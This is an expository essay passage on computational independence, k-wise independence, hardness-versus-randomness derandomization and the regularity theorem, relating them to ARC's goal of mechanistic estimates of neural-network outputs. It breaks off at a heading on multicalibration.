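In *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)*, Dal Lago, Davoli and Kapron (2024) trace the idea to Yao's 1982 work on encryption and an explicit definition by Fay in 2014. Fay's definition requires only that observers can't tell (X, Y) from some independent pair (X′, Y′), whose marginals may be slightly different. Dal Lago and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to comparing (X, Y) with the product of its own marginals, as long as an efficient algorithm can sample the variables. If observers can't tell the pairs apart, they can't tell X from X′ or Y from Y′ either, so we can swap the variables one at a time, as in a hybrid argument.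 The proof needs sampling because an observer that receives only X has to supply its own Y. They also show that a pair of strings is pseudorandom exactly when each string is pseudorandom and the two are computationally independent.

Encryption is an example where one of the variables can be far from random. Suppose we encrypt a 200-bit message by XORing it with a 200-bit key. If the key is truly random, the ciphertext is exactly independent of the message, which is Claude Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy. If the key instead comes from a generator with a 100-bit seed, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. Each ciphertext is then compatible with at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible messages, so message and ciphertext are no longer independent. But an observer that could detect the dependence could also tell the generator's output from random bits. If no efficient observer can do that, message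 and ciphertext are computationally independent, even when the message is ordinary English. Dal Lago and colleagues prove that an encryption scheme is secure against efficient eavesdroppers exactly when message and ciphertext are computationally independent for every message distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample.

### Independence given something else

An observer that also sees the seed can rerun the generator and recover the message. Whether two variables look independent depends on what else the observer knows, so we need a conditional version of the definition. Suppose we draw a value of a third variable Z, then draw X and Y separately, each from its distribution given that value. X and Y are computationally independent given Z if an observer that sees all three values can't tell them from a draw of the real X, Y and Z.

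Tao's advanced heuristic uses the same method. For each value of Z, it multiplies the average of X by the average of Y, then averages these products over Z. If X and Y lie between 0 and 1 and observers have an advantage of at most δ, this estimate of E[XY] is wrong by at most δ. For the two AND gates, conditioning on the shared bit b makes δ zero, which is why the heuristic gave the exact answer earlier.

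Choosing Z is difficult. If Z is the circuit's whole input, fixing Z makes every gate a constant. Constants are always independent, so the estimate is exact, but computing it means going through every input. A bad choice of Z can also create dependence. If X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is X XOR Y, anyone who knows Z and X can work out Y. The advanced heuristic avoids this problem because it conditions on what causes a correlation, and here Z is an effect of X and Y.

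### Uncorrelated, pairwise independent, independent

Zero correlation is a much weaker condition. It says that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] for the variables themselves, but promises nothing about functions of them. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X². The correlation is zero, although X determines Y completely. Now replace negative values of X with zero, as many units in neural networks do with their totals. The average of the new X times Y is 1/3, while the product of their averages is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. A correlation has appeared that wasn't there before. (This can't happen with two bits, for which zero correlation and independence are the same thing.)

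With three or more variables, each pair can be independent when the whole collection isn't. The simplest example is two fair bits and their XOR, the toy generator from earlier. It produces four strings, each with probability 1/4:

| X | Y | X XOR Y | Parity of the three | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

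Any two of the columns for X, Y and X XOR Y contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, so every pair is exactly independent. But the three bits together always have parity 0, and their majority is 1 with probability 3/4. For three independent fair bits, parity and majority would each be 1 with probability 1/2.

The error in the majority is more worrying for neural networks, because a single neuron can compute a majority by adding up its inputs and checking whether the total is at least 2. The total has mean 3/2 and variance 3/4, the same as for independent bits, because these depend only on single bits and pairs of bits. So even someone who had found every covariance to be zero would predict the wrong output for this neuron.

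More variables can make the error larger. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 pool balls that start on the left half of a frictionless table, and ask how likely it is that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds. Each ball then has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on the left, and treating the balls as independent gives a 50% chance that most of them are. Pairwise independence would not be enough to justify this answer. For example, if we start with four independent fair bits and compute the XOR of each of their 15 non-empty subsets, we get 15 fair bits, every two of which are independent. But unless the original four are all 0, exactly eight of the 15 are 1, so the majority is 1 with probability 15/16. If the balls behaved like these bits, the 50% estimate would be badly wrong, and studying the balls two at a time could not reveal the error.

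### What k-wise independence guarantees

Pairwise independence is the case k = 2 of k-wise independence, which requires every group of k variables to be exactly independent. For bits, theorists usually also require each bit to be fair. Generators of such bits work without any unproved conjecture about hard problems, as Goldreich notes for the pairwise case. For general k, a standard construction produces n bits from a seed of roughly k log n bits.

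For k below n, k-wise independence is not enough to fool every small observer. In a random string of n bits with an even number of 1s, any n − 1 bits are independent and fair, but the remaining bit is the XOR of the others, so an observer with n − 1 XOR gates can distinguish the string from n independent fair bits. For some weaker observers, however, k-wise independence with k below n is provably enough.

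An observer that reads at most k bits has no advantage in telling k-wise independent bits from truly random ones. Bun (2022) notes in *Bounded Independence Fools AC0* that this includes decision trees of depth k, which read up to k bits and may use the earlier ones to choose which to read next. We can write the output of such a tree as a polynomial with one term for each path through it. Each term involves at most k bits, so each term, and therefore the output, has the same average under k-wise independence as under true randomness.

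A halfspace may depend on every bit, but only through a weighted sum. It outputs +1 if the sum reaches some threshold and −1 otherwise. *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) proved that replacing fully independent bits with k-wise independent ones changes the average output of any halfspace by at most ε, provided that k is at least C·log²(1/ε)/ε², where C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 400. An earlier result by Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled shows that k can't be much smaller, even for a simple majority.

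The proof places the halfspace between two polynomials of degree at most k, one never below it and the other never above it. On truly random bits, the average of each polynomial is within ε of the halfspace's average. On k-wise independent bits, the polynomials have the same averages and the halfspace still lies between them, so its average changes by at most ε. To construct the polynomials, Diakonikolas and colleagues first suppose that no single weight dominates. The sum then follows a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so they only need to approximate a step function of one variable. If some weights are much larger than the rest, they handle those inputs separately. Once those inputs are fixed, the remaining sum is either nearly normal or usually too small to change the answer.

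Constant-depth circuits are the other main case. They have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs, and may also use NOT gates. In 1990 Linial and Nisan conjectured that a fairly small k fools them, and Braverman (2009), in *Poly-logarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits*, proved it. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, Harsha and Srinivasan (2016), in *On Polynomial Approximations to AC0*, give the successive bounds on the k that is enough for error ε:

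| Result | Sufficient k |
|---|---|
| Braverman | (log(s/ε)) to a power of order d² |
| Tal | (log(s/ε)) to a power of order d |
| Harsha and Srinivasan | (log s) to a power of order d, times log(1/ε) |

They also cite an example by Mansour showing that k must be at least about (log s)ᵈ⁻¹·log(1/ε). For a million gates, depth 4 and an error of one in a thousand, this bound is roughly 20³ × 10 = 80,000, ignoring constant factors. If such a circuit has fewer than 80,000 inputs, a guarantee that covers all circuits of its size and depth may require full independence.

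*Poly logarithmic independence fools bounded depth boolean circuits* explains why Braverman's proof needs two kinds of approximating polynomial. The first kind is close to the circuit on average over random strings, but may be far off on the relatively few strings that a k-wise independent distribution produces. The second kind equals the circuit on almost all strings from both distributions, but can be enormously wrong on the rest. Braverman uses a polynomial of the second kind, together with a small circuit that detects its errors. He approximates this error-detecting circuit with a polynomial of the first kind, then multiplies the original polynomial by one minus this approximation to suppress the errors.

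Whether random even-parity strings look uniformly random also depends on the observer. A constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs exponentially many gates to compute parity, so much smaller circuits of this type can't reliably distinguish these strings from uniformly random ones. An observer with XOR gates can easily do so by computing the parity.

### From fair bits to activations

A neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is large enough computes a halfspace, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem extends to a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, because that unit's average output is the integral, over all thresholds t > 0, of the probability that the sum exceeds t. If the sum never exceeds M, the error in this average is at most Mε. So either kind of neuron has almost the same average output on k-wise independent fair bits as on fully independent ones.

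Activations, however, are numbers rather than fair bits, and their distributions are often very lopsided. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extends the theorem to many other distributions, under some technical conditions, and to combinations of several halfspaces. But combinations require much more independence. If m neurons with thresholds feed an AND gate, a k of about m⁶/ε² is sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten neurons and an error of 0.1, this is about 100 million, far more than the number of activations in a typical layer.

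A more serious problem is that these theorems require every group of k variables to be exactly independent. For constant-depth circuits, *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) shows that near-independence within each group isn't enough in general, even if the deviations shrink as the number of variables grows.

Small dependences between inputs can add up to a large effect on a single neuron. Suppose a hidden coin controls 1,000 bits. If it lands heads, each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.55, and if it lands tails, with probability 0.45. Each bit is still fair overall, and any two have a correlation of only 0.01. An observer that sees two of the bits has an advantage of at most 0.005 at telling them from independent fair bits. But a neuron that fires when more than 525 of the bits are 1 would fire about 47% of the time on these bits, compared with about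 5% on independent fair bits. The bits are independent conditional on the coin, so Tao's advanced heuristic would give the correct answer, but only to someone who knew about the coin.

Testing a layer for exact k-wise independence isn't practical. A layer with 1,000 activations has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and no finite number of samples can show that even one group is exactly independent. A k-wise independent generator doesn't need such tests because its algebraic construction guarantees the property, but training gives no such guarantee for activations.

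## How hard problems yield deterministic estimates

A k-wise independent generator provably fools only certain simple observers. To fool every circuit up to a given size, complexity theorists build generators from problems that they believe no small circuit can solve. They use these generators to estimate quantities deterministically, as a heuristic estimator is also meant to do.

### The circuit acceptance problem

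A circuit with n input bits and one output bit has 2ⁿ possible inputs. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed finding the fraction of these inputs on which the circuit outputs 1 as a test problem for heuristic estimators. We solved a small instance, the circuit with two AND gates, by trying all eight inputs, but a circuit with 100 input bits would need about 10³⁰ runs.

Some kinds of circuit allow a faster exact count. A k-CNF formula is an AND of many ORs, each taking k of the inputs or their negations. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that counts the inputs satisfying such a formula. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is roughly 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n). For large n this is far less than 2ⁿ, but still more than any polynomial. We can turn any circuit into a 3-CNF formula with the same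 number of solutions, but this adds a variable for each gate, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every input when a circuit has many more gates than inputs.

Random sampling makes it easy to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1. If we run it on 2,500 random inputs and take the fraction that give 1, the typical error is at most 0.01, however large the circuit is. It is hard to get a similarly accurate estimate deterministically in a reasonable time.

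A deterministic polynomial-time method that estimated, to within 0.1, the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 would remove the coin flips from many algorithms. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that some randomized algorithm solves in polynomial time, answering correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If we fix the input to such an algorithm, we get a circuit whose inputs are the coin flips. The circuit outputs 1 on at least 2/3 of the possible sequences of flips if the answer is yes, and on at most 1/3 if the answer is no. The method could tell these cases apart, so P would equal BPP.

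Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* illustrates the difficulty with a problem from algebra. Given a complicated formula for a polynomial, built from additions and multiplications, we want to know whether everything in it cancels to zero. We can test this by plugging in random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial rarely comes out as zero. A fixed list of m² test points would work for every formula with m operations, and almost any list of that length chosen at random would do. But nobody knows how to produce such a list deterministically in polynomial time without an unproved assumption.

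### Stretching a seed with a hard function

In 1988 Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to build a generator from a function that is hard to compute. Let f turn n bits into one bit. Suppose that every circuit with at most S gates computes f correctly on a random input with probability below 1/2 + 1/S, so small circuits do hardly better than guessing. The generator has to compute f, but it may take time exponential in n, because a generator for derandomization can run for longer than its observers.

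The simplest construction outputs the seed z followed by f(z), which adds one bit. The bits of z are perfectly random, so by Yao's theorem, an observer that distinguished the output from random bits would yield a predictor for the last bit. That predictor would be a small circuit for f.

To add two bits, we can split the seed into halves and append f of each half. A predictor for the second extra bit also receives the first, which it could not have computed itself. This doesn't help, because the two halves are independent. As in the proof of Yao's theorem, we can fix the first half at its most favourable value. Building that value and the corresponding output of f into the predictor again gives a small circuit for f.

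With k separate blocks we can add k bits. But every block uses up at least one seed bit, so the output is at most twice as long as the seed. Derandomization may need a million output bits from a seed of a few dozen bits.

Nisan and Wigderson solved this by letting the blocks overlap. Each output bit is f applied to the seed bits at a different set of n positions, and any two sets share at most d positions. A family of sets like this is called a combinatorial design.

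For example, arrange 25 seed bits in a 5 × 5 grid, with rows and columns numbered 0 to 4. Take all 125 formulas y = ax² + bx + c in which a, b and c are between 0 and 4, and replace every result with its remainder after division by 5. Each formula selects five cells, one for each value of x. Two different formulas of this kind give the same y for at most two values of x, so any two selections share at most two cells. A 25-bit seed therefore produces 125 output bits. (This only illustrates the arrangement. No function of five bits is hard to compute.)

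Arora and Barak describe designs with 2^(d/10) selections from a seed of a little over 10n²/d bits. If d is a fixed fraction of n, the seed length grows linearly with n, while the number of output bits grows exponentially.

### From an observer to a circuit for f

If an observer can tell the generator's m output bits from random ones with advantage ε, the proof that the generator works turns that observer into a small circuit for f.

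1. By Yao's theorem, a circuit of about the same size can predict some output bit, say bit i, from the bits before it. It succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m.
2. Bit i is f(x), where x consists of the n seed bits in selection i. The rest of the seed also affects the earlier output bits. Some fixed setting of the rest does at least as well as the average, so fix it at that setting. The bits of x remain random.
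3. Each earlier output bit now depends only on the positions that its selection shares with selection i. There are at most d of these, so a table with 2ᵈ entries can list the bit's value in every case.
4. Build all of these tables into the predictor. The result is a circuit that takes x alone and outputs f(x) with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m. It has at most about m·2ᵈ more gates than the observer.
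5. If f is too hard for circuits of that size, no such observer can exist.

In the 5 × 5 example, the predictor for the last bit would need 124 tables with at most four entries each. With 1,000 output bits and overlaps of up to 20 positions, the tables could have about a billion entries in total, so f would have to be hard even for circuits with billions of gates. Hardness here means that no small circuit for f exists, whether or not anyone could find it, so it doesn't matter that filling in the tables may take a very long time.

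Complexity theorists call this trade "hardness versus randomness". If the generator fails, we get a small circuit for a problem we thought was hard.

### The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem

Nisan and Wigderson needed a function that small circuits get wrong on nearly half of all inputs. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that it is enough to have a function f on which every small circuit makes at least one mistake. One proof uses an error-correcting code, which stores data with enough redundancy to recover it from a damaged copy. The proof encodes the table of all f's values and treats the encoded table as a new function. A circuit that computes the new function slightly better than chance gives us a badly damaged copy of the encoded table. A somewhat larger circuit could use that copy to compute f correctly on every input, which contradicts the assumption about f.

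Their theorem states that P = BPP if an algorithm can compute some function in time 2^(cn), for a constant c, but any circuit computing it needs at least 2^(εn) gates, for a constant ε > 0. Such a function gives a generator whose seed length is proportional to the logarithm of the number of output bits. There are then only polynomially many seeds, so we can run a randomized algorithm on the generator's output for every seed and take the majority answer. In Arora and Barak's version, every relevant observer has an advantage below 0.1. An algorithm that is right with probability 2/3 with truly random bits is therefore still right on more than 56% of the seeds, and the majority answer is correct.

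The same procedure solves the circuit acceptance problem. The fraction of seeds on which the circuit outputs 1 is within 0.1 of the fraction of all inputs on which it does, and a generator with a smaller advantage gives a smaller error.

Weaker assumptions give slower algorithms:

| Circuit size that the hard function requires | Time to solve any BPP problem deterministically |
|---|---|
| 2^(εn) for some ε > 0 | Polynomial |
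| 2 to the power n^ε for some ε > 0 | Quasi-polynomial (2 to a power of log n) |
| More than any polynomial | Subexponential (below 2 to the power n^ε for every ε > 0) |

A randomly chosen function of n bits is almost certainly hard, requiring more than 2^(0.99n) gates to compute. But a random function has no description short enough to compute it from, and nobody has proved a bound like this for a function that can be computed within the theorem's time limit.

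OpenAI's counting algorithm recently ruled out one natural candidate for the hard function. It shows that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input satisfies a 3-CNF formula, doesn't require exponentially large circuits, although Arora and Barak had thought it reasonable to believe that it does. But the theorem needs only one hard function, and its time limit of 2^(cn) allows problems that seem much harder than 3SAT. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm doesn't improve on the best methods for some other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem. Arora and Barak report that most researchers believe P = BPP.

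Pseudorandomness may be partly why nobody has proved the assumption. Many proofs that a function needs large circuits use a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. An efficient algorithm can often check for this property, given a table of the function's values. Such an algorithm would distinguish pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits, from truly random ones. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich concluded that no proof of this kind can succeed if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist.

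### What a deterministic estimate costs

A polynomial number of seeds can still be huge. If the circuit has a million gates and the seed has 3 log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 60, there are a million cubed, or 10¹⁸, seeds to try. At a million runs per second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years, while running 2,500 random inputs would take a few milliseconds. The factor of 3 is only an example. The theorem guarantees that some constant works, but it could be much larger.

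Even an ideal generator would need more runs than random sampling does. Suppose a generator has 50,000 possible outputs. A circuit with about 850,000 gates can check whether a string's first 17 bits match those of any of these outputs, and output 1 if they do. It outputs 1 on every string the generator produces, but on at most 38% of random strings. So a generator that fools all circuits with a million gates needs more than 50,000 seeds.

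A deterministic estimate with a proven generator needs extra runs, but it removes the risk of a bad random sample. If a one-in-a-billion risk is acceptable, random sampling can achieve it with much less computation by drawing a few times as many inputs.

### Goldreich's converse

Goldreich (2010), in *In a World of P=BPP*, showed that any proof of P = BPP, even one that doesn't use generators, would produce them. His result is about promise problems, which are yes-or-no problems where an algorithm has to be right only on certain inputs. An example is telling circuits that accept at least 2/3 of their inputs from circuits that accept at most 1/3, with no requirement for circuits in between.

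Goldreich's "targeted" generators receive a seed and a particular string, such as the description of a circuit. Their output has to look random only to efficient observers that receive the same string. He proved that targeted generators with short enough seeds exist if and only if P = BPP for promise problems. The generators imply P = BPP by the usual method of trying every seed. For the converse, he uses the fact that a randomly chosen list of strings would almost certainly fool the observers, and that a randomized algorithm can check whether a given list does. If P = BPP, deterministic algorithms can both choose and check the list, which then serves as the generator.

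The converse is partial because it derives generators from derandomization but doesn't identify the hard functions that derandomization requires. Arora and Barak note that fully derandomizing BPP would still require proving some lower bounds on circuit size. Proving unconditionally that P = BPP therefore involves much the same obstacle as proving that a particular function is hard.

### What became unconditional in 2026

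Two of the 2026 results mentioned earlier, L = BPL and VP ≠ VNP, bear on derandomization. Aaronson calls L = BPL one of the great derandomization conjectures short of P = BPP. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a version of the L = BPL proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, about a week after releasing the original.

L = BPL saves memory rather than time. An algorithm whose memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input length has only polynomially many possible states. Complexity theorists already knew that we can list the probability of each state and update the list after every coin flip, which gives the exact probability of each final answer in polynomial time. The new result is that a deterministic algorithm can reach the right answer using only logarithmic memory. Neither method helps with circuits in general,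 because a circuit that holds 1,000 bits at once can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a neural network has to hold a whole layer of activations.

The other result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, can compute the determinant with polynomially many gates, and VP ≠ VNP implies that they can't do the same for the permanent.

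Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day in November. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound, 2 to a power of order (log n)^(4/3). For n = 1,000,000, ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 2⁵⁴, which is less than n³. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. Both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson expects that this is how they avoid Razborov and Rudich's obstacle.

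The clearest consequence for derandomization is in algebra. Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo had already adapted the Nisan–Wigderson generator to polynomials, with the permanent as a possible hard function. Their theorem turns a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial into a deterministic, subexponential-time test of whether a formula of moderate degree cancels to zero. This test is slower than the polynomial-time one researchers want, but it no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

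The circuit acceptance problem requires a function that is hard for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and VP ≠ VNP doesn't supply one. According to Computational Complexity, the closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is that circuits with polynomially many gates and a depth of order (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. Even this doesn't follow from the new result. The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem also requires a much larger lower bound, of the form 2^(εn), so P = BPP remains unproved.

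### Random inputs and internal values

If someone proves P = BPP, we could replace a circuit's random inputs with pseudorandom ones and still get nearly the right average. But this wouldn't justify treating the values inside the circuit as independent.

For example, connecting X and Y, the two AND gates that share the input b, to a third AND gate gives another small circuit. A generator that fools this circuit must keep the circuit's average output close to the true 1/8, not the 1/16 that independence would give. In general, pseudorandom inputs preserve every dependence between gates that a small circuit can detect. This makes the estimate of the final output accurate, whereas assuming independence would remove those dependences.

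The method also treats the circuit as a black box. With a Nisan–Wigderson generator, the list of inputs depends on the circuit's size but not on its wiring. We run the circuit on each input and count. Targeted generators can use a description of the circuit to choose the inputs, but we still get the estimate by running the circuit on them. For the circuit with two AND gates, the count would be about 1/4, but it would not show that b matters. Tao's advanced heuristic gives the same number and traces it to b.

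### ARC's demand for a mechanistic estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants mechanistic estimates of a network's average output, meaning estimates deduced from the network's structure. Sampling is inductive, because it relies on untried inputs behaving like the ones we have tried. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that the method should avoid random and pseudorandom sampling. This rule excludes the Nisan–Wigderson approach, even though that approach is deterministic.

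ARC's example is a network that outputs 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs. A rough argument from its structure gives an estimated average output of 0. We then run the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for every other input, having no structural reason to change it. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should change its answer only when given that explanation.

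A mechanistic estimator can still run the network in some cases. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, a rough argument puts its average output at 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the gap. ARC argues that a gap this large across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is too unlikely to be an accident, so something in the circuit must account for it. Gates might share inputs, as X and Y do. Or the output might depend on only ten of the inputs, and happen to be 1 for just 49% of their 1,024 settings. An explanation that identifies those ten inputs gives the estimator a reason to ignore the other 90, so it can try all 1,024 settings and get the exact average.

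In 2025 ARC made this goal more precise with what it calls the matching sampling principle. An estimator receives a network's weights and an explanation whose length is at most proportional to that of the weights. The estimator should take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and produce an estimate whose squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, the accuracy expected from 1/ε² random samples. For a network that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, 10,000 runs correspond to a typical error of 0.005.

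An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the average. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts and asks for the average output over the second part, given a randomly chosen value of the first. The first part has far too many possible values for an explanation to list an answer for each. ARC conjectures that a suitable estimator exists for every network architecture, but has so far worked mainly on networks with random weights and on a simple kind of trained network.

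### Is an accurate number enough?

Sampling is good enough for many purposes. With a few thousand samples, we can tell whether a model makes a certain mistake on 1% or 5% of its inputs. Sampling also doesn't require anyone to find the connections inside the model, such as the input b that the two AND gates share.

A mechanistic estimate also might not give a person more insight than a count. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to humans. An algorithm would read it and return a number. If people can't follow the reason behind that number, and nobody has defined what counts as a reason, it is fair to ask why the number should be better than an equally accurate one that has no reason behind it.

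Sampling sometimes can't produce an equally accurate number. Its error is additive, so an estimate that is good to within 0.01 can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁸. A proof of P = BPP wouldn't change this. A method that always estimated acceptance fractions to within, say, 50% of their true value would have to return zero for a circuit that never outputs 1 and a positive number for any other. It would therefore decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1, which is at least as hard as 3SAT. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can achieve that accuracy for all circuits from their wiring alone.

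An explanation can supply information that would be too hard to find by searching, such as the fact that the three one-in-a-million conditions in ARC's earlier example are independent. It can also remain useful when circumstances change. If catastrophic outputs are rare because three conditions rarely coincide, we know to check whether new inputs make them coincide more often, which we wouldn't know from just a count of catastrophic outputs on the old inputs. ARC also hopes to use explanations to notice when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

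So ARC asks for reasons largely because it wants accurate estimates where sampling is too slow. It hopes, but has not proved, that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because those have more structure to exploit. This hope also depends on treating values inside the network as independent wherever the explanation gives no connection between them, a step that derandomization never needs.

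## Splitting an object into known structure and a random-looking remainder

An obvious objection to presuming independence is that real objects, including the primes and trained networks, have plenty of structure. The best theoretical reply is to model that structure first and presume randomness only in what is left. The corrected twin prime estimate did this, in the spirit of Tao's advanced heuristic, by accounting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and treating everything else as random. A 2009 theorem shows that every bounded function, however complicated, can be split this way.

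### The regularity theorem

Let g be any function that gives a number between −1 and 1 for each input x, such as a trained network or a huge table of coin flips. Let h be a model of g, so the remainder is g − h. We choose a class F of observers, which are functions f with the same range as g. An observer's score is the average of f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) over randomly drawn inputs. If the score is far from 0, the observer partly predicts where the model is too low and where it is too high.

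In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved that for any g, any F and any ε > 0, there is a model h against which every observer in F scores between −ε and ε. The model is also simple, because we can build it by combining about 1/ε² observers from F, no matter how complicated g is or how many inputs there are.

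If h is the average of g, an observer's score is E[fg] − E[f]E[g], the covariance of f and g. A low score for every observer means we can estimate E[fg] by multiplying the averages of f and g, as we would under the presumption of independence. If g has structure that the observers can detect, no constant h gives every observer a low score, but E[fg] is still within ε of E[fh] for a non-constant h.

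Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) restate this in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* for a function g that outputs 0 or 1. If we replace g(x) with the flip of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability h(x), an observer that sees x and the result can hardly tell the difference. So we model g with h and treat the rest as fresh randomness.

The model may still predict individual values poorly. If g is a table of coin flips, written as −1 and 1, the model h = 0 fools every small observer but predicts none of the entries.

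### The proof

Trevisan and colleagues give two proofs. One uses game theory, and the other builds the model one observer at a time:

1. Start with h = 0. The squared error, E[(g − h)²], is then at most 1.
2. Look for an observer f in F that scores above ε. (If one scores below −ε, use −f instead.) If there is none, stop, because h is the model we want.
3. Otherwise, replace h with h + εf.
4. The new squared error is E[(g − h)²] − 2ε·E[f(g − h)] + ε²·E[f²]. Since f scored above ε, the second term subtracts more than 2ε². The third adds at most ε². The squared error therefore falls by more than ε².
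5. Go back to step 2. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² rounds.

For ε = 0.1, this means at most 100 rounds. If each observer has up to 1,000 gates, the model needs at most about 100,000 gates, plus some to add up the results. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 rounds.

For example, let a, b and c be independent fair bits, written as −1 and 1, and let g be their majority. Then g = ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc. Suppose at first that each observer reads only one bit. With ε = 0.1, the observer that reads a starts with a score of 0.5. Each time we add 0.1a to the model, that score falls by 0.1, so the observer stops succeeding after four rounds. The same happens with the observers that read b and c.

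| Model h | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of abc | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4a | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.4a + 0.4b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c − 0.4abc | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

After 12 rounds, no observer that reads one bit can detect anything in the remainder, but one that computes the parity abc still can. If F includes that observer, four more rounds remove most of what is left.

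The 12-round model outputs 1.2 when all three bits are 1, although g never exceeds 1. Trevisan and colleagues avoid this by limiting the model's output to the range from −1 to 1 in every round. They add a term to the squared error to track the amount cut off, and the process still takes at most 1/ε² rounds.

### Observers as arguments

We can read this algorithm as an account of revisable reasoning. At each stage, we presume that no observer in F correlates with the remainder. Finding one that does gives us an argument against that presumption, such as "the majority tends to agree with a". We then add that observer to the model and presume the same about the new remainder. We need at most 1/ε² revisions, however many observers F contains.

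This is close to what Christiano and colleagues want from a heuristic estimator. One difference is that they accept that a valid argument may move an estimate away from the truth, whereas here every successful observer reduces the squared error averaged over all inputs. The error can still grow on particular inputs. For example, adding 0.4a increases it whenever b and c both differ from a.

They also want the order of the arguments not to matter, but here it can. Suppose g is a, the only observers are a and the majority of a, b and c, and ε = 0.1. If we use a for as long as it succeeds, we end with the model 0.9a, which fools both observers. If we start with the majority and switch whenever an observer stops succeeding, we end with 0.8a plus 0.2 times the majority, which also fools both.

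### Hard cores and dense models

The regularity theorem gives short proofs of two older results. The first is Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core lemma. It shows that if every small circuit gets some yes-or-no function g wrong on at least 10% of inputs, then there is a core of inputs on which somewhat smaller circuits do hardly better than guessing. In the strongest version, due to Thomas Holenstein, the core contains 20% of all inputs. It can't be larger in general, because guessing on 20% of inputs already produces errors on 10% of all inputs.

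To find such a core, Trevisan and colleagues take a model h with values between 0 and 1 and weight each input by the model's error there. The model is itself a fairly small circuit, so its average error, and therefore the size of the core, is at least 10%. The model can be too low only where g is 1 and too high only where g is 0. Since observers can't tell these two kinds of error apart, they can't predict g on the core. Casacuberta and colleagues raise this guarantee to the full 20% by using a stronger kind of model, described below.

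The second result is the dense model theorem, which came out of work by Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler on patterns in the primes. *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) gives the general statement. When a set makes up a sizeable share of a pseudorandom set, efficient observers can't tell it from some other set (strictly, a distribution) that is dense, meaning that it makes up a sizeable share of the whole domain. Primes are rare among all numbers, but they make up a sizeable share of a suitable pseudorandom set, so results about dense sets can be extended to them.

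For example, suppose a generator turns 100-bit seeds into 200-bit strings, and we learn that the first bit of the seed is 1. The possible outputs may no longer look uniformly random. But if the generator fools slightly larger observers, the theorem shows that the outputs still look like draws from a distribution spread over about half of all 200-bit strings.

### Multicalibration

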